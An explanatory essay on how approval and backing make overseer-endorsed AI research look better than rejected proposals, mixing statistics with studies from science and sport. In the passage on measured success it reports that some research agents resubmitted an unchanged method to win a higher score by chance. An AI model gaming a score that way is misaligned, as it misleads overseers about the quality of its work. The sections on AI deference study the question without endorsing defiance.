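# How approval inflates the apparent success of AI research endorsed by its overseers

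## How can approving a research project make it look like the right choice?

AI systems now propose research as well as carry it out, and an overseer, meaning a person or committee with authority over these systems, decides which proposals go ahead. An approved project gets computing power, money, staff and patience that a rejected one mostly does without, and these raise its chance of success. Approved projects can therefore look better than rejected ones even if the overseer had no talent for telling good proposals from bad.

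Suppose an AI proposes 20 equally good projects, and its overseer, who has the budget for ten, picks ten at random. With the full backing that approval brings, each has a 50% chance of success. The AI tries the other ten anyway, using spare computing time and without help, and each has a 20% chance. On average, 5 of the 10 approved projects will succeed, compared with 2 of the 10 rejected ones. Anyone reading this record would take the overseer for a good judge of research. But if the overseer had picked the other ten projects instead, the average result would still be 5 successes among the approved projects and 2 among the rejected ones.

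With only ten projects on each side, luck affects the totals. Even so, the approved projects come out ahead in roughly 89 of every 100 repetitions of this draw and the rejected projects in about 4, with ties in the rest. More data would only strengthen the mistaken impression that the overseer chose well. With 2,000 proposals, about 500 of 1,000 approved projects would succeed, against about 200 of 1,000 rejected ones, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The approved projects really would succeed more often, but not because of the overseer's judgement.

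### Who decides what AI agents work on

At the large AI companies, people still make most of the decisions about which research to pursue. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people there set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When the company sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share.

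OpenAI followed up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

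OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise could come partly from better delegation and partly from better agents. The figures cannot separate the two. Human help can also make an agent's record harder to interpret. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The October percentages exclude such cases; counting them would credit the agents with some of the researchers' work.

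AI systems are starting to contribute research ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff still complained about the agents' research judgement. At Anthropic, a rival lab, the AI model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

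Some experiments go further and let agents pick their own line of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on reducing faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. Each agent read the literature, ranked a few candidate methods, trained a model with its top choice for about half an hour on one processor, checked the score and repeated the process. In 30 runs the agents started from an idea written by an experienced safety researcher, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner infer that current agents may not need such guidance.

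That inference is plausible because the two sets of runs differed only in the starting idea. If the human-led runs had also received twice the training time, a better result from them would have been little evidence about human ideas. Ordinary research management has no such safeguard, because an overseer's preference for one project over another amounts to giving it the larger budget.

This matters because labs will have to decide how far a capable research agent should defer to its overseer when they disagree about what is worth trying. A natural approach is to record each proposal that the AI favours and the overseer rejects, then compare how those proposals and the approved projects fared after a year or two. If 50% of the overseer's choices succeeded and 20% of the AI's rejected favourites did, a developer might conclude that the AI should defer more readily, and train it to do so. That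 would be a mistake in the case of the 20 proposals, because the AI's rejected favourites were as good as anything the overseer chose.

The error has a price. An AI that learns to distrust its own good ideas stops pressing them, and the research they would have led to never happens. There is a risk on the other side as well. Someone who knows that the record flatters overseers may wave it away entirely and give an AI more latitude than its judgement deserves. (There are also reasons for deference that have nothing to do with who picks better projects, keeping people in control of a powerful system being the obvious one. A corrected record would leave those standing.)

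### Two outcomes for every proposal

Statisticians have a notation that makes the trouble easier to see. Each proposal has two possible outcomes. Write Y(1) for its result if the overseer approves it and Y(0) for its result if the overseer does not, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both are facts about the same proposal, but the world only ever reveals one of them. Let A be 1 for an approved proposal and 0 for a rejected one. Then the result that goes into the record is

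Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0).

Overseers who approve a project see how it turns out with their approval, but not what would have happened if they had rejected it. The reverse is true when they reject one, and nobody can go back and try both decisions on the same proposal from the same starting point.

Suppose that backing never ruins a project that would have worked without it. Then 4 of the 20 proposals would succeed either way, 6 would succeed only with backing, and 10 would fail regardless. The proposals are equally good in the sense that no one can tell beforehand which is which. A random draw puts about half of each kind in the backed group and half in the unbacked group.

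| What would happen to the proposal | Y(1) | Y(0) | Among the 10 approved | Among the 10 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without backing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Succeeds only with backing | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fails either way | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Successes in the record | | | 5 | 2 |

The middle row causes all of the distortion. Three of the approved projects succeeded because they were approved, and three of the rejected ones failed because they were rejected. In the record, those three failures look exactly like the five that would have happened anyway. An overseer reviewing all eight would probably count each as a bad idea avoided, and would be wrong about three of them.

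The **approval effect** for a single proposal is Y(1) − Y(0), its measured success with approval minus its measured success without. The average over the 20 proposals is 0.5 − 0.2, or 30 percentage points. The effect depends on the lab as much as on the proposal, since a lab that gives approved projects ten times as much computing power as other projects will have a larger effect than one that gives them twice as much. It also depends on how many projects share the backing. If the overseer approved all 20, the same staff would have to cover twice as many projects, and the success rate might fall below 50%.

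The **selection difference** is the gap between approved and rejected proposals when both get the same treatment. If that treatment is full backing, it is

E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(1) | A = 0],

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among those with". In words: the success rate of the approved proposals, minus the success rate the rejected ones would have had with approval. This is the number that tells whether the overseer can pick. In the invented case it is zero. One could also compare the two groups with neither getting any backing, and the answer might come out differently. An overseer may have a good eye for ideas that need a great deal of computing power and no eye at all for ideas that work on a shoestring.

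**Confounding** occurs when two groups differ both in the thing under study and in something else that affects the result, so that a comparison mixes the two effects. For example, if doctors give a drug to their healthier patients, a researcher may mistake the effect of the patients' better health for the effect of the drug. In that case, the way patients were chosen distorts the measured effect of the treatment. Here the problem is reversed, because we want to know how well overseers choose projects, but their approval can also affect how those projects turn out. Working out how much of an observed gap is due to each takes some algebra, which is included with the comparison of approved projects and the AI's rejected proposals.

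The outcome here is **measured success**, meaning whatever the graders, citation counts or benchmarks (standard tests with a score) recorded. It can differ from how good the work is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge one way this happens in their own study. The headline score for their agents is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Some of the agents discovered this themselves and resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. If approval gives a project more computing time, the project can make more attempts and get a better top score without a better idea. Approval would then raise measured success without improving the science, and this is only one of several ways it can affect a project.

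### Missing outcomes and unequal outcomes

A rejected proposal often has no outcome to compare with those of approved projects, because nobody tried it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where a court that keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have turned up if released.

Sometimes somebody does try a rejected proposal, but under worse conditions. An agent might run it overnight on idle machines, or a junior researcher might give it two weeks without telling anyone. The result then goes into the record beside those of projects that had a team and six months.

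People easily confuse missing outcomes with unequal outcomes because both problems concern rejected proposals. Judging the overseer's choice under full backing requires Y(1) for the proposals that the overseer rejected, and nobody has it in either case. A missing outcome leaves a blank in the record, which a careful analyst will at least notice. An unequal outcome puts Y(0) there instead, in the same units and under the same column heading as the Y(1) of the approved projects, with nothing to show that it is a different quantity. A record with no gaps can therefore mislead more than one with many.

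Real records will usually contain both, and someone has to choose which rejected proposals to retry. If the AI retries only those that need few resources, or a researcher retries only those that look most promising, the retried proposals no longer represent all the rejected ones, and their success rate is skewed for a second reason.

### The Matthew effect

The idea that recognition helps produce the success that seems to justify it is much older than AI research. Its best-known statement in the study of science is *The Matthew Effect in Science*, published in 1968 by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. He drew largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and took the name from a line in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". The effect is that scientists with considerable reputations get more credit than scientists who are not yet established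 for comparable contributions.

In Merton's account, recognition also brings resources, and this step, unlike credit alone, would produce the 5-against-2 record. Honoured scientists receive expanded facilities for further work, and centres of proven excellence receive far larger resources than centres that have yet to prove themselves. *Matthew effect (in science)*, a short modern glossary entry by Kalandadze, includes funding in the definition and describes a modest initial advantage growing into a substantial one. Among the 20 proposals, there was no initial advantage at all.

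One laureate told of a scientist who had an idea for an experiment but couldn't get anyone to do it. The idea was practically forgotten. Later others did the experiment, became famous and won the Nobel Prize. The laureate thought the scientist would have been famous too if somebody had been willing to try it at the start, but "as it is, he's a footnote." Until someone ran the experiment, the people who had declined it had no reason to think they had made a mistake.

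Merton also explains why a rejected candidate isn't necessarily worse than an accepted one. The French Academy fixed its membership at 40, so it was bound to leave out people of equal talent, including Descartes and Molière. He calls their place "the 41st chair". Some exclusions come from bad judgement, but he argues that more come from having a fixed number of places. Likewise, an overseer with 20 good proposals and a budget for ten projects will have to reject ten good ones, whatever the method of choice.

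Even the grading of research can depend on who did it. The British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had somehow come off the manuscript. When the committee learned who had written it, they found merits in it after all, so the paper's measured success rose although its text hadn't changed.

Such stories are hard to turn into a measurement. In Merton's figures, six American universities produced 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctoral graduates who later became Nobel laureates. The universities' laboratories and teachers may have made the difference. But these universities also attracted a disproportionate share of the most promising students, many of whom would perhaps have done as well elsewhere. The first explanation is an approval effect and the second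 is a selection difference, and the percentages are consistent with either or any mix of the two.

Merton's argument carries over to AI research only in part. He wrote about reputations that people build over their careers, while an overseer's approval attaches to a single project. An AI's proposal also has no famous author, so its standing among the staff may come mostly from the approval. Merton's evidence was largely testimony. He thought it worth something because the laureates were describing an injustice that had benefited them, but he wrote that "next to nothing is known" about how often editors, referees and other gatekeepers favour the eminent.

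## What does approval add to a project after the decision?

Approval can improve a project's work, for instance by bringing more computing time and a skilled researcher to fix mistakes. It can also make the same work look better, because graders who know that the lab's leaders chose a project may grade it more leniently. The approval effect includes both, since both raise measured success.

It still matters to a lab whether backing improves research or approval only raises scores. In the first case, a rejected proposal could have produced a real result with the same help, while in the second, the help would have raised its grade without improving the science.

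A little notation separates the two. Let q₁ be the quality that a project reaches with approval and q₀ the quality it reaches without. Let g(q, a) be the result that graders record for work of quality q, where a is 1 if the work carries the label "approved" and 0 if it doesn't. The approval effect then has two parts:

Y(1) − Y(0) = [g(q₁, 1) − g(q₀, 1)] + [g(q₀, 1) − g(q₀, 0)].

The first bracket is the gain from better work and the second is the gain from the label alone. In the invented case of 20 equally good proposals, approval raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. Suppose graders would have passed 30% of the unapproved work if they had thought it was approved. Then 10 points of the 30-point increase come from the label and 20 from better work. An ordinary record never contains the 30% figure, because nobody grades unapproved work believing it was approved. To measure it, researchers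 have to mislead graders about approval on purpose or find a case where graders were already mistaken.

| What approval brings | How it affects the record | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Money, computing power, staff | Larger experiments, and more attempts at a high score | Work and score |
| Skilled attention | Able people find errors and strengthen the idea | Work |
| Patience | The project survives its early failures | Work |
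| Follow-up | Others add money, effort or further studies | Work, sometimes only the score |
| Generous grading | Reviewers judge the same work more kindly | Score |
| Extra citations | More readers notice and cite the same work | Score |
| Attention drawn from rivals | Rejected proposals do worse than they otherwise would | The other side of the comparison |

### Computing power

An AI project with ten times the computing budget can train larger models, repeat noisy experiments and try more variants of its idea. Much of the resulting improvement is real, but some of it can be the luck that Chen and colleagues acknowledged in their agents' best scores. If a team tries ten equally good variants of a method, its best score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the random error. With 100 variants, it will be too high by about 2.5, so the tenfold budget can raise the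 best score by about one standard deviation even if the method is no better.

A fresh test of the winning method removes the part of its score that came from luck and keeps any improvement that came from the extra computing. Labs that compare approved and rejected projects by their best reported scores will therefore overstate the benefit of backing, even when that benefit is real.

### Skilled attention

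A physics laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo has left an unusually full record of what happened to one proposal after approval. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that chose a research question, worked out the theory and ran the experiment. People assembled the apparatus and set the safety limits. The case illustrates how much an approver can add, but because the approver was an AI agent in the role of principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group), it doesn't show what kinds of research human overseers prefer.

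The apparatus measures the spins of tiny defects in diamond, which respond to sequences of microwave pulses. Each spin responds slightly differently, so experimenters need calibration measurements to predict how the whole collection will respond to a new sequence. The agents were trying to find the smallest number of calibrations that would be enough.

Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals. Some repeated known results, some had faulty logic, and others were too minor or could not feasibly be tested. It finally accepted a revision of a proposal it had rejected. It had chosen that idea as the best starting point and written a critique, which a new group of agents used to reformulate the problem.

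The accepted proposal put an upper limit of 8L² + 6L + 1 on the number of calibrations needed for sequences of up to L pulses. After accepting it, the principal investigator took over the mathematics and proved that L² + 1 calibrations are always enough and that fewer cannot be guaranteed to work. This lowered the number from 91 to 10 for sequences of up to three pulses, and from 325 to 37 for sequences of up to six. Anyone grading the finished project would see an exact formula, although the proposal had contained only a loose bound.

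Another agent then checked the result independently and stress-tested it on a supercomputer. When the principal investigator threw out the first experimental design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same measurements, a manager agent suggested redesigning the experiment instead of stopping. Most of the rejected ideas got no comparable help. Some of them might have improved as much with it, but there is no way to tell from one approved project without a comparison group. The case shows how skilled attention helps a project, but not how much it usually helps.

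It also shows that overseers can help a proposal even when they reject it. Here, a critique that explained how to repair an idea led to the only proposal that succeeded. The recorded gap in success between approved and rejected proposals will be smaller if overseers comment carefully on the ones they reject than if they reject them without comment.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured one small part of this channel, the willingness of experts to look at a piece of work at all. For the experiment, a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by two of the team. One was Vernon L. Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and the other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institution. Some invitations named only Smith, some named only Inoua and some named nobody. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when they saw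 Smith's name, compared with 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. Smith's name made researchers more willing to review the paper, but the gap between the last two figures is too small to show that Inoua's name made them less willing.

### Patience

Research often fails several times before it works. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, a project succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and 49% of the time with three. Giving approved projects more attempts could alone produce almost exactly the gap in the case of the 20 proposals.

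Overseers may be patient with a project because they have already committed to it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, or the sunk-cost effect when the commitment is money already spent. The best-known field evidence comes from the National Basketball Association (NBA), where every player's performance is on record. Teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft, and players picked early cost more, so an early pick is something like an expensive approved project.

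In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) tested whether teams gave early draft picks more playing time than their performance deserved. After accounting for performance, injuries, trades and position, they found that teams still played early picks more and kept them longer. Each place earlier in the draft added about 23 minutes to a player's second season and about 14 to his fifth. All else equal, the first pick would play about 640 more minutes than the 29th in the second season and 390 more in the fifth, when players rarely exceed 3,000 minutes in a season.

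Part of this has innocent explanations. Weak teams get the early picks, so their new players face less competition for a place. Early picks may also be popular with fans, or may have talent that the statistics miss. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, gathered data on 229 players from later drafts and added measures of these factors, including the strength of each player's backup, an outside expert's rankings from before the draft and the prices of players' trading cards. They expected the effect to disappear, but it remained at about half its original strength and faded after a few years.

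Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, found even less. They studied 409 players drafted from 1995 to 2005 and looked for a sudden drop in playing time at two cutoffs. One was the end of the "lottery" picks, which go to teams that missed the previous season's playoffs. The other was the end of the first round, after which players no longer received guaranteed three-year contracts. Players just above and just below a cutoff should be nearly alike, so a drop there would suggest that the teams' commitment was the cause. They found little or no drop, and where there was a clear difference, the players just below the cutoff played more.

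This result counts against the idea that a label such as "first-round pick" gets a player extra patience. It is weaker evidence about a commitment that declines gradually from the first pick to the last, because such a commitment would cause no sudden drop at either cutoff. A later Canadian study used salaries instead of draft order and found that when two players performed equally well, the higher-paid one played slightly more (University of Guelph, *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved*, 2019). Together, the basketball studies suggest a real but small effect that wears off.

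Research overseers probably have more room for misplaced patience than basketball coaches do. Camerer and Weber point out that escalation normally needs some ambiguity about future costs and benefits, so they found it surprising in basketball, where teams see how a player performs every night. A research project may go months without a clear result. Camerer and Weber also mention a study of banks in which the tendency to write off bad loans was correlated with turnover among managers. That would fit a reluctance to give up on one's own decisions, though they note that new managers may hold a different honest opinion of the old loans.

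Patience with an approved project can also be wise, for instance if the overseer has good reasons to expect a late success. But whether or not it is wise, it affects the project's record in the same way, by giving the project extra attempts that the rejected one didn't have.

### Follow-up

Early success attracts further help. In an AI lab, colleagues may reuse an approved project's code, run its next experiment or assign more agents to the project. Because this help normally goes to promising work, it is hard to know how much the first endorsement contributed.

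To isolate the effect of early success, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues handed it out at random on four websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the experiment. On Kickstarter, where members of the public fund projects, the team took 200 new projects that had no donations and gave money to a random 100 of them. Other people then contributed to 70% of the projects that received the gift and 39% of the rest, with averages of 2.49 and 1.11 donations per project. Because chance decided who got the money, the two groups were equally promising on average, so the gap of 31 percentage points is the effect of approval alone.

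A single favourable rating had a similar though weaker effect on the review site Epinions. Two weeks later, reviews with the extra rating had received 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. The first experiment on the petition site Change.org found no significant effect, but it covered only 200 petitions, which differed widely. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later posted 400 petitions that were much more alike, and found that petitions went on to collect more signatures the more they were given at the start.

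Whether a project received an early gift mattered more than how many it received. In another Kickstarter test, 32% of projects with no gift attracted later money. One gift raised this to 74%, and four gifts raised it to 87%, but the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. If the same holds in a research lab, much of the follow-up that approved projects attract may come from the sign of approval itself, and halving their budgets would remove much less than half of it.

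According to *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, the random gifts multiplied later success by a factor that stayed mostly stable. With a steady multiplier, the gap between equal projects grows over time. If one project picks up two citations a month and its equal picks up one, the gap is 6 citations after half a year and 24 after two years. A lab that waits longer to compare its approved and rejected proposals will see a larger difference, and may mistake the growth for stronger evidence of good judgement.

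The support that follows approval can improve the work or only raise its score. Money on Kickstarter pays for the project, so it can improve what gets made, but a positive rating on Epinions doesn't change the review. The experiments also involved strangers with little at stake. Colleagues in a lab know more about the research and should be harder to sway, but they have stronger motives to join a project that the leadership supports.

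### Generous grading

In their reviewing experiment, Huber and colleagues also tested whether an author's name changes the verdict on finished work. For this part, the invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Reviewers then received the same manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name on the paper, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. Acceptance or only minor changes was the recommendation of 59% of those who saw Smith's name and 10% of those who saw Inoua's. Reviewers also rated the same conclusions as better supported by the same data when they thought a laureate had written the paper.

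A lenient first review can lead to a real success. At this journal, papers whose reviewers asked for revisions in the first round had a 93% chance of publication. Anyone who later counted published papers would count such a paper as a success, with no way to tell that its reviewers had been lenient.

The contrast between a Nobel laureate and a near-unknown is extreme, and a research manager's approval carries much less prestige. But the reviewers had no stake in the paper, whereas an overseer who grades a project they approved is also judging their own decision. In a 1988 study that Camerer and Weber cite, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. This too could reflect an honest difference of opinion, since supervisors presumably hire people they think well of.

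If an overseer usually chooses well, approval is a clue to quality, just as a laureate's name is, and a grader can reasonably take it into account. But a grade based partly on trust in the overseer's judgment can't also be evidence that the judgment is good. Trials of overseers' choices can avoid this circularity by not telling graders which projects were approved.

### Citations to finished work

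Citations raise the same difficulty, because a prominent scientist may get more of them for being prominent or for doing better work. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, separated the two by looking at papers published before their authors became Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators. This prestigious appointment brings a biomedical scientist both status and a large research budget. The budget could not have improved a paper already in print, so any jump in its citations after the appointment had to come from how people saw it.

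They paired each winner's paper with one by a strong contender who had not received the appointment. The two papers came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had nearly identical citation histories up to the appointment. Overall, the winners' papers gained only a little afterwards. The gain was concentrated in papers published the year before the appointment. Over the next ten years, these received 24 more citations than their counterparts, which averaged 68. That increase of about a third was enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile of the citation distribution to the 81st. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed little or no boost.

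The same data offer tentative evidence of the resource channel. Azoulay and colleagues found that the winners' citation advantage was larger for papers written after the appointment than for older papers. More than a third of this larger advantage disappeared when they paired only papers from the same journal. They took this as a sign that the award's resources had improved the winners' later work. But the institute could also have picked scientists who were about to improve, so Azoulay and colleagues relied on the older papers for their main test.

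For finished research, the citation bonus from status alone seems modest. It was larger where readers had less information for judging a paper. The bonus was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and was concentrated in papers on newer topics and papers that drew on distant fields. This is worrying for AI research proposals, because many will be new, unfamiliar and without an established author.

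### Research that is hard to check

If kind grading matters most where quality is uncertain, it should matter a great deal in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Checking a mathematical proof is a crisp task, while judging whether tests on small models are evidence about the honesty of a much more capable one is fuzzy. The paper's main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. These include choosing which research directions deserve resources, so people are likely to get approval decisions themselves wrong without noticing.

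In physics, later experiments usually expose a mistaken judgement eventually. Alignment research has fewer safe opportunities for this, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody can release a dangerous system just to learn whether the safety research was right. An approved project that was graded too generously may therefore keep that grade for years. Training research agents to please human judges makes this worse, because the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges are worst at catching.

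In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the field because it looks to him like ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about conceptual work, where there may be no experiment to run and the main check is people thinking about the argument. He also notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

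Carlsmith distinguishes between judging work by its content and judging it by the process that produced it. People normally do both, and they rely more on the process when the content is hard to assess. Approval by a respected overseer is evidence about the process, so a grader who struggles to assess the content will rely on it. Approval has few ways to influence an automatic benchmark score, but it may influence the grading of a conceptual argument about future AI systems more than anything in the argument does.

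Overseers' records will thus be least reliable where labs most need to check the overseers' judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people at a later stage of automation will act much like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. Much of the evidence from science funding should therefore become more relevant to AI research as agents take over more of the work.

### What happens to rival projects

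Approval can also hurt the projects that don't get it. *Status Spillovers*, by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, used the same Howard Hughes appointments to study scientists who had already published papers on topics closely related to the winners' work. Before an appointment, citations to these related papers followed almost the same trend as citations to a comparison group from the same journal issues. Afterwards, citations to the related papers fell by about 7% a year relative to the comparison group and didn't recover.

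Reschke and colleagues doubt that the winners simply collected the citations their neighbours lost, because the winners' own gains were modest and each winning paper had an average of 27 neighbours. Some readers presumably turned from the neighbours to the winner, but the researchers suggest that other scientists left the area to the prizewinner and worked on something else. Consistent with this, the neighbours lost more than two and a half times as many citations from papers in the immediate area as from papers outside it.

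The effect was reversed in little-known fields, where a prize drew attention to everybody. Neighbours who had written papers with the winner were also spared. A lab that approves one project in an obscure area might likewise help the rejected projects there, but in a crowded area approval would probably hurt them.

Approving one project can affect another's chance of success. This complicates the notation of two outcomes for every proposal, because Y(0), the result of a proposal without approval, now depends on what else the overseer approved. Suppose that approving one project draws colleagues away from a similar unapproved one and cuts its chance of success from 20% to 15%. The recorded gap in success rates between approved and unapproved projects grows from 30 to 35 percentage points, even though the approved project's chance of success stays at 50%.

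AI systems may be especially prone to this problem because their proposals tend to resemble one another. In the diamond laboratory, 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals were versions of a few ideas, before the manager agent told the proposing agents to avoid them. An overseer who approves one version of a popular idea may reject several near-copies, and people will then see little reason to work on those. The drop in citations that Reschke and colleagues found was mostly in the more closely related half of the neighbouring papers.

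### When approval counts against a project

Approval can also hurt a project, because people watch approved projects more closely and expect more of them. *The Paradox of Awards* examines chief executives who won awards from American news magazines. Their pay rose more at first and less later, which reduced the overall benefit of the award. The evidence suggests this was partly because the media and analysts paid them more attention and expectations of them rose. Reschke and colleagues mention research in which audiences judged cultural products more harshly after a prize, perhaps because the prize had led them to expect too much. They also cite Harriet Zuckerman's finding that Nobel laureates face heavy demands for speeches and similar duties, which take time away from research.

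Closer scrutiny can turn an apparent success into a failure. In the diamond experiment, the first full run met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set in advance. But two control measurements failed because the signal drifted during the run. Part of the drift was a sudden step when somebody switched on the room lights. The principal investigator recorded the run as inconclusive, and the agents changed their procedure and tried again for six hours. The second run met the criteria and passed the controls.

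If an agent had tested a rejected idea overnight without those controls, a run like the first would probably have been recorded as a success. The approved project faced a harder test, and it did well in the end because it also got a second attempt. In a lab that checks approved work strictly but allows no second attempt, approval could lower a project's measured success and make the overseer look like a worse judge than they are.

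## Is this a self-fulfilling prophecy?

An overseer usually approves a proposal because they expect it to do well, and the backing that follows helps it do well. This looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining it as a false belief that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief come true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail, frightened depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and it fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

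Approval only partly meets this definition. Merton requires the belief to be false at the start, but an overseer's belief may be true. Suppose approved proposals succeed 60% of the time with full backing, while rejected ones would succeed 50% of the time with full backing but succeed only 20% of the time without it. The overseer's picks are better by 10 percentage points, but the recorded gap is 40 points.

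The overseer also predicts that the approved projects will succeed more often and believes that they were better proposals in the first place. These two beliefs are easy to confuse, but backing can make only the first one true. Merton's bank really does become insolvent, whereas in the example of the 20 equally good proposals, the ten rejected ones stay as good as the ten that went ahead.

Merton's examples of racial prejudice fit this case better than his example of a bank run. Mississippi at the time spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, while a politician from the state cited the small proportion of Black physicians as evidence that Black people were inferior. The unequal spending helped produce figures that seemed to support this belief, but it didn't make the belief true.

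Finally, Merton's definition requires the belief to cause the behaviour. The overseer of the 20 proposals chose at random, with no belief about which were better, and the record still came out at 5 successes against 2. Unequal backing is therefore enough to produce an approval effect, but the effect is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if a prediction determines which proposals get the backing.

### A broader definition

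King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement that the belief be false. In their account, a prediction is self-fulfilling if somebody finds it credible and acts on it, the action affects a system that is sensitive to it, and the predicted outcome comes about as a result. The prediction may be found credible for poor reasons, such as the predictor's reputation or the lack of any other prediction. The actor can also be a computer, so the definition covers an automated system that allocates computing power according to its own forecasts.

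King and Mertens also count some predictions as self-fulfilling even though they would have come true anyway. Suppose the overseer had predicted success for all ten approved projects. Three succeeded only because of the backing, and King and Mertens would call those predictions "transformative". Two more would have succeeded without it. If the backing still produced the success, say because an expert solved a problem that the team would have solved later, the prediction was "operative". If the backing played no part, the prediction was "self-securing", which they don't count as self-fulfilling. The other five projects failed despite their backing, so those predictions were wrong.

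Their definition covers both better work and more lenient grading. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, so the pupil learns more, or may just mark the same essay more generously.

In a classic experiment described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified certain children who were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. They had actually picked these children, about 20% of the total, at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Psychologists have argued ever since about how large and how general the effect is, but the design closely resembles an overseer approving proposals at random and telling the staff that those proposals are the promising ones.

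### Why the record cannot correct the belief

A wrong prediction normally fails, which gives the people relying on it some warning. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, without knowing that a software fault has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime there, so the forecasts seem accurate and her trust in them grows. A second captain changes which officers patrol the predicted places, but not how many. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and starts to question the forecasts. A third sends officers away from the predicted places, so her force records less crime there and she too learns that something is wrong. Only the first captain has no reason to look for the fault, because her own actions made the forecasts come true.

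Suppose a lab always backs research direction X and never backs direction Y, and projects succeed 50% of the time in X and 20% of the time in Y. X may be the better direction, with backing making no difference. Or the two directions may be equally good, with any project succeeding 50% of the time with backing and 20% without. Both explanations fit the results, so the lab can't tell from its success rates whether it was wrong to favor X.

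| Chance of success | X with backing | Y without backing | Y with backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality explanation | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Backing explanation | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The lab only ever sees the first two columns, which are identical. If s of n projects in X succeed and r of m projects in Y succeed, the probability of that exact record is

0.5ˢ × 0.5ⁿ⁻ˢ × 0.2ʳ × 0.8ᵐ⁻ʳ

under either explanation. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, is therefore always 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds on an explanation after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. An overseer who starts out 90% sure that X is the better direction, and 10% sure that backing explains everything, should still be exactly 90% sure after ten thousand projects.

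In practice the overseer is likely to become more confident, because the record does rule out other possibilities. Suppose they compare the quality explanation only with the possibility that both directions always have a 35% chance of success. With 5 successes in 10 for X and 2 in 10 for Y, the record favours the quality explanation by about 2.8 to 1. With 50 in 100 and 20 in 100, it does so by about 25,000 to 1. The record supports the backing explanation, which the overseer never considered, just as strongly, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence for the overseer's judgement.

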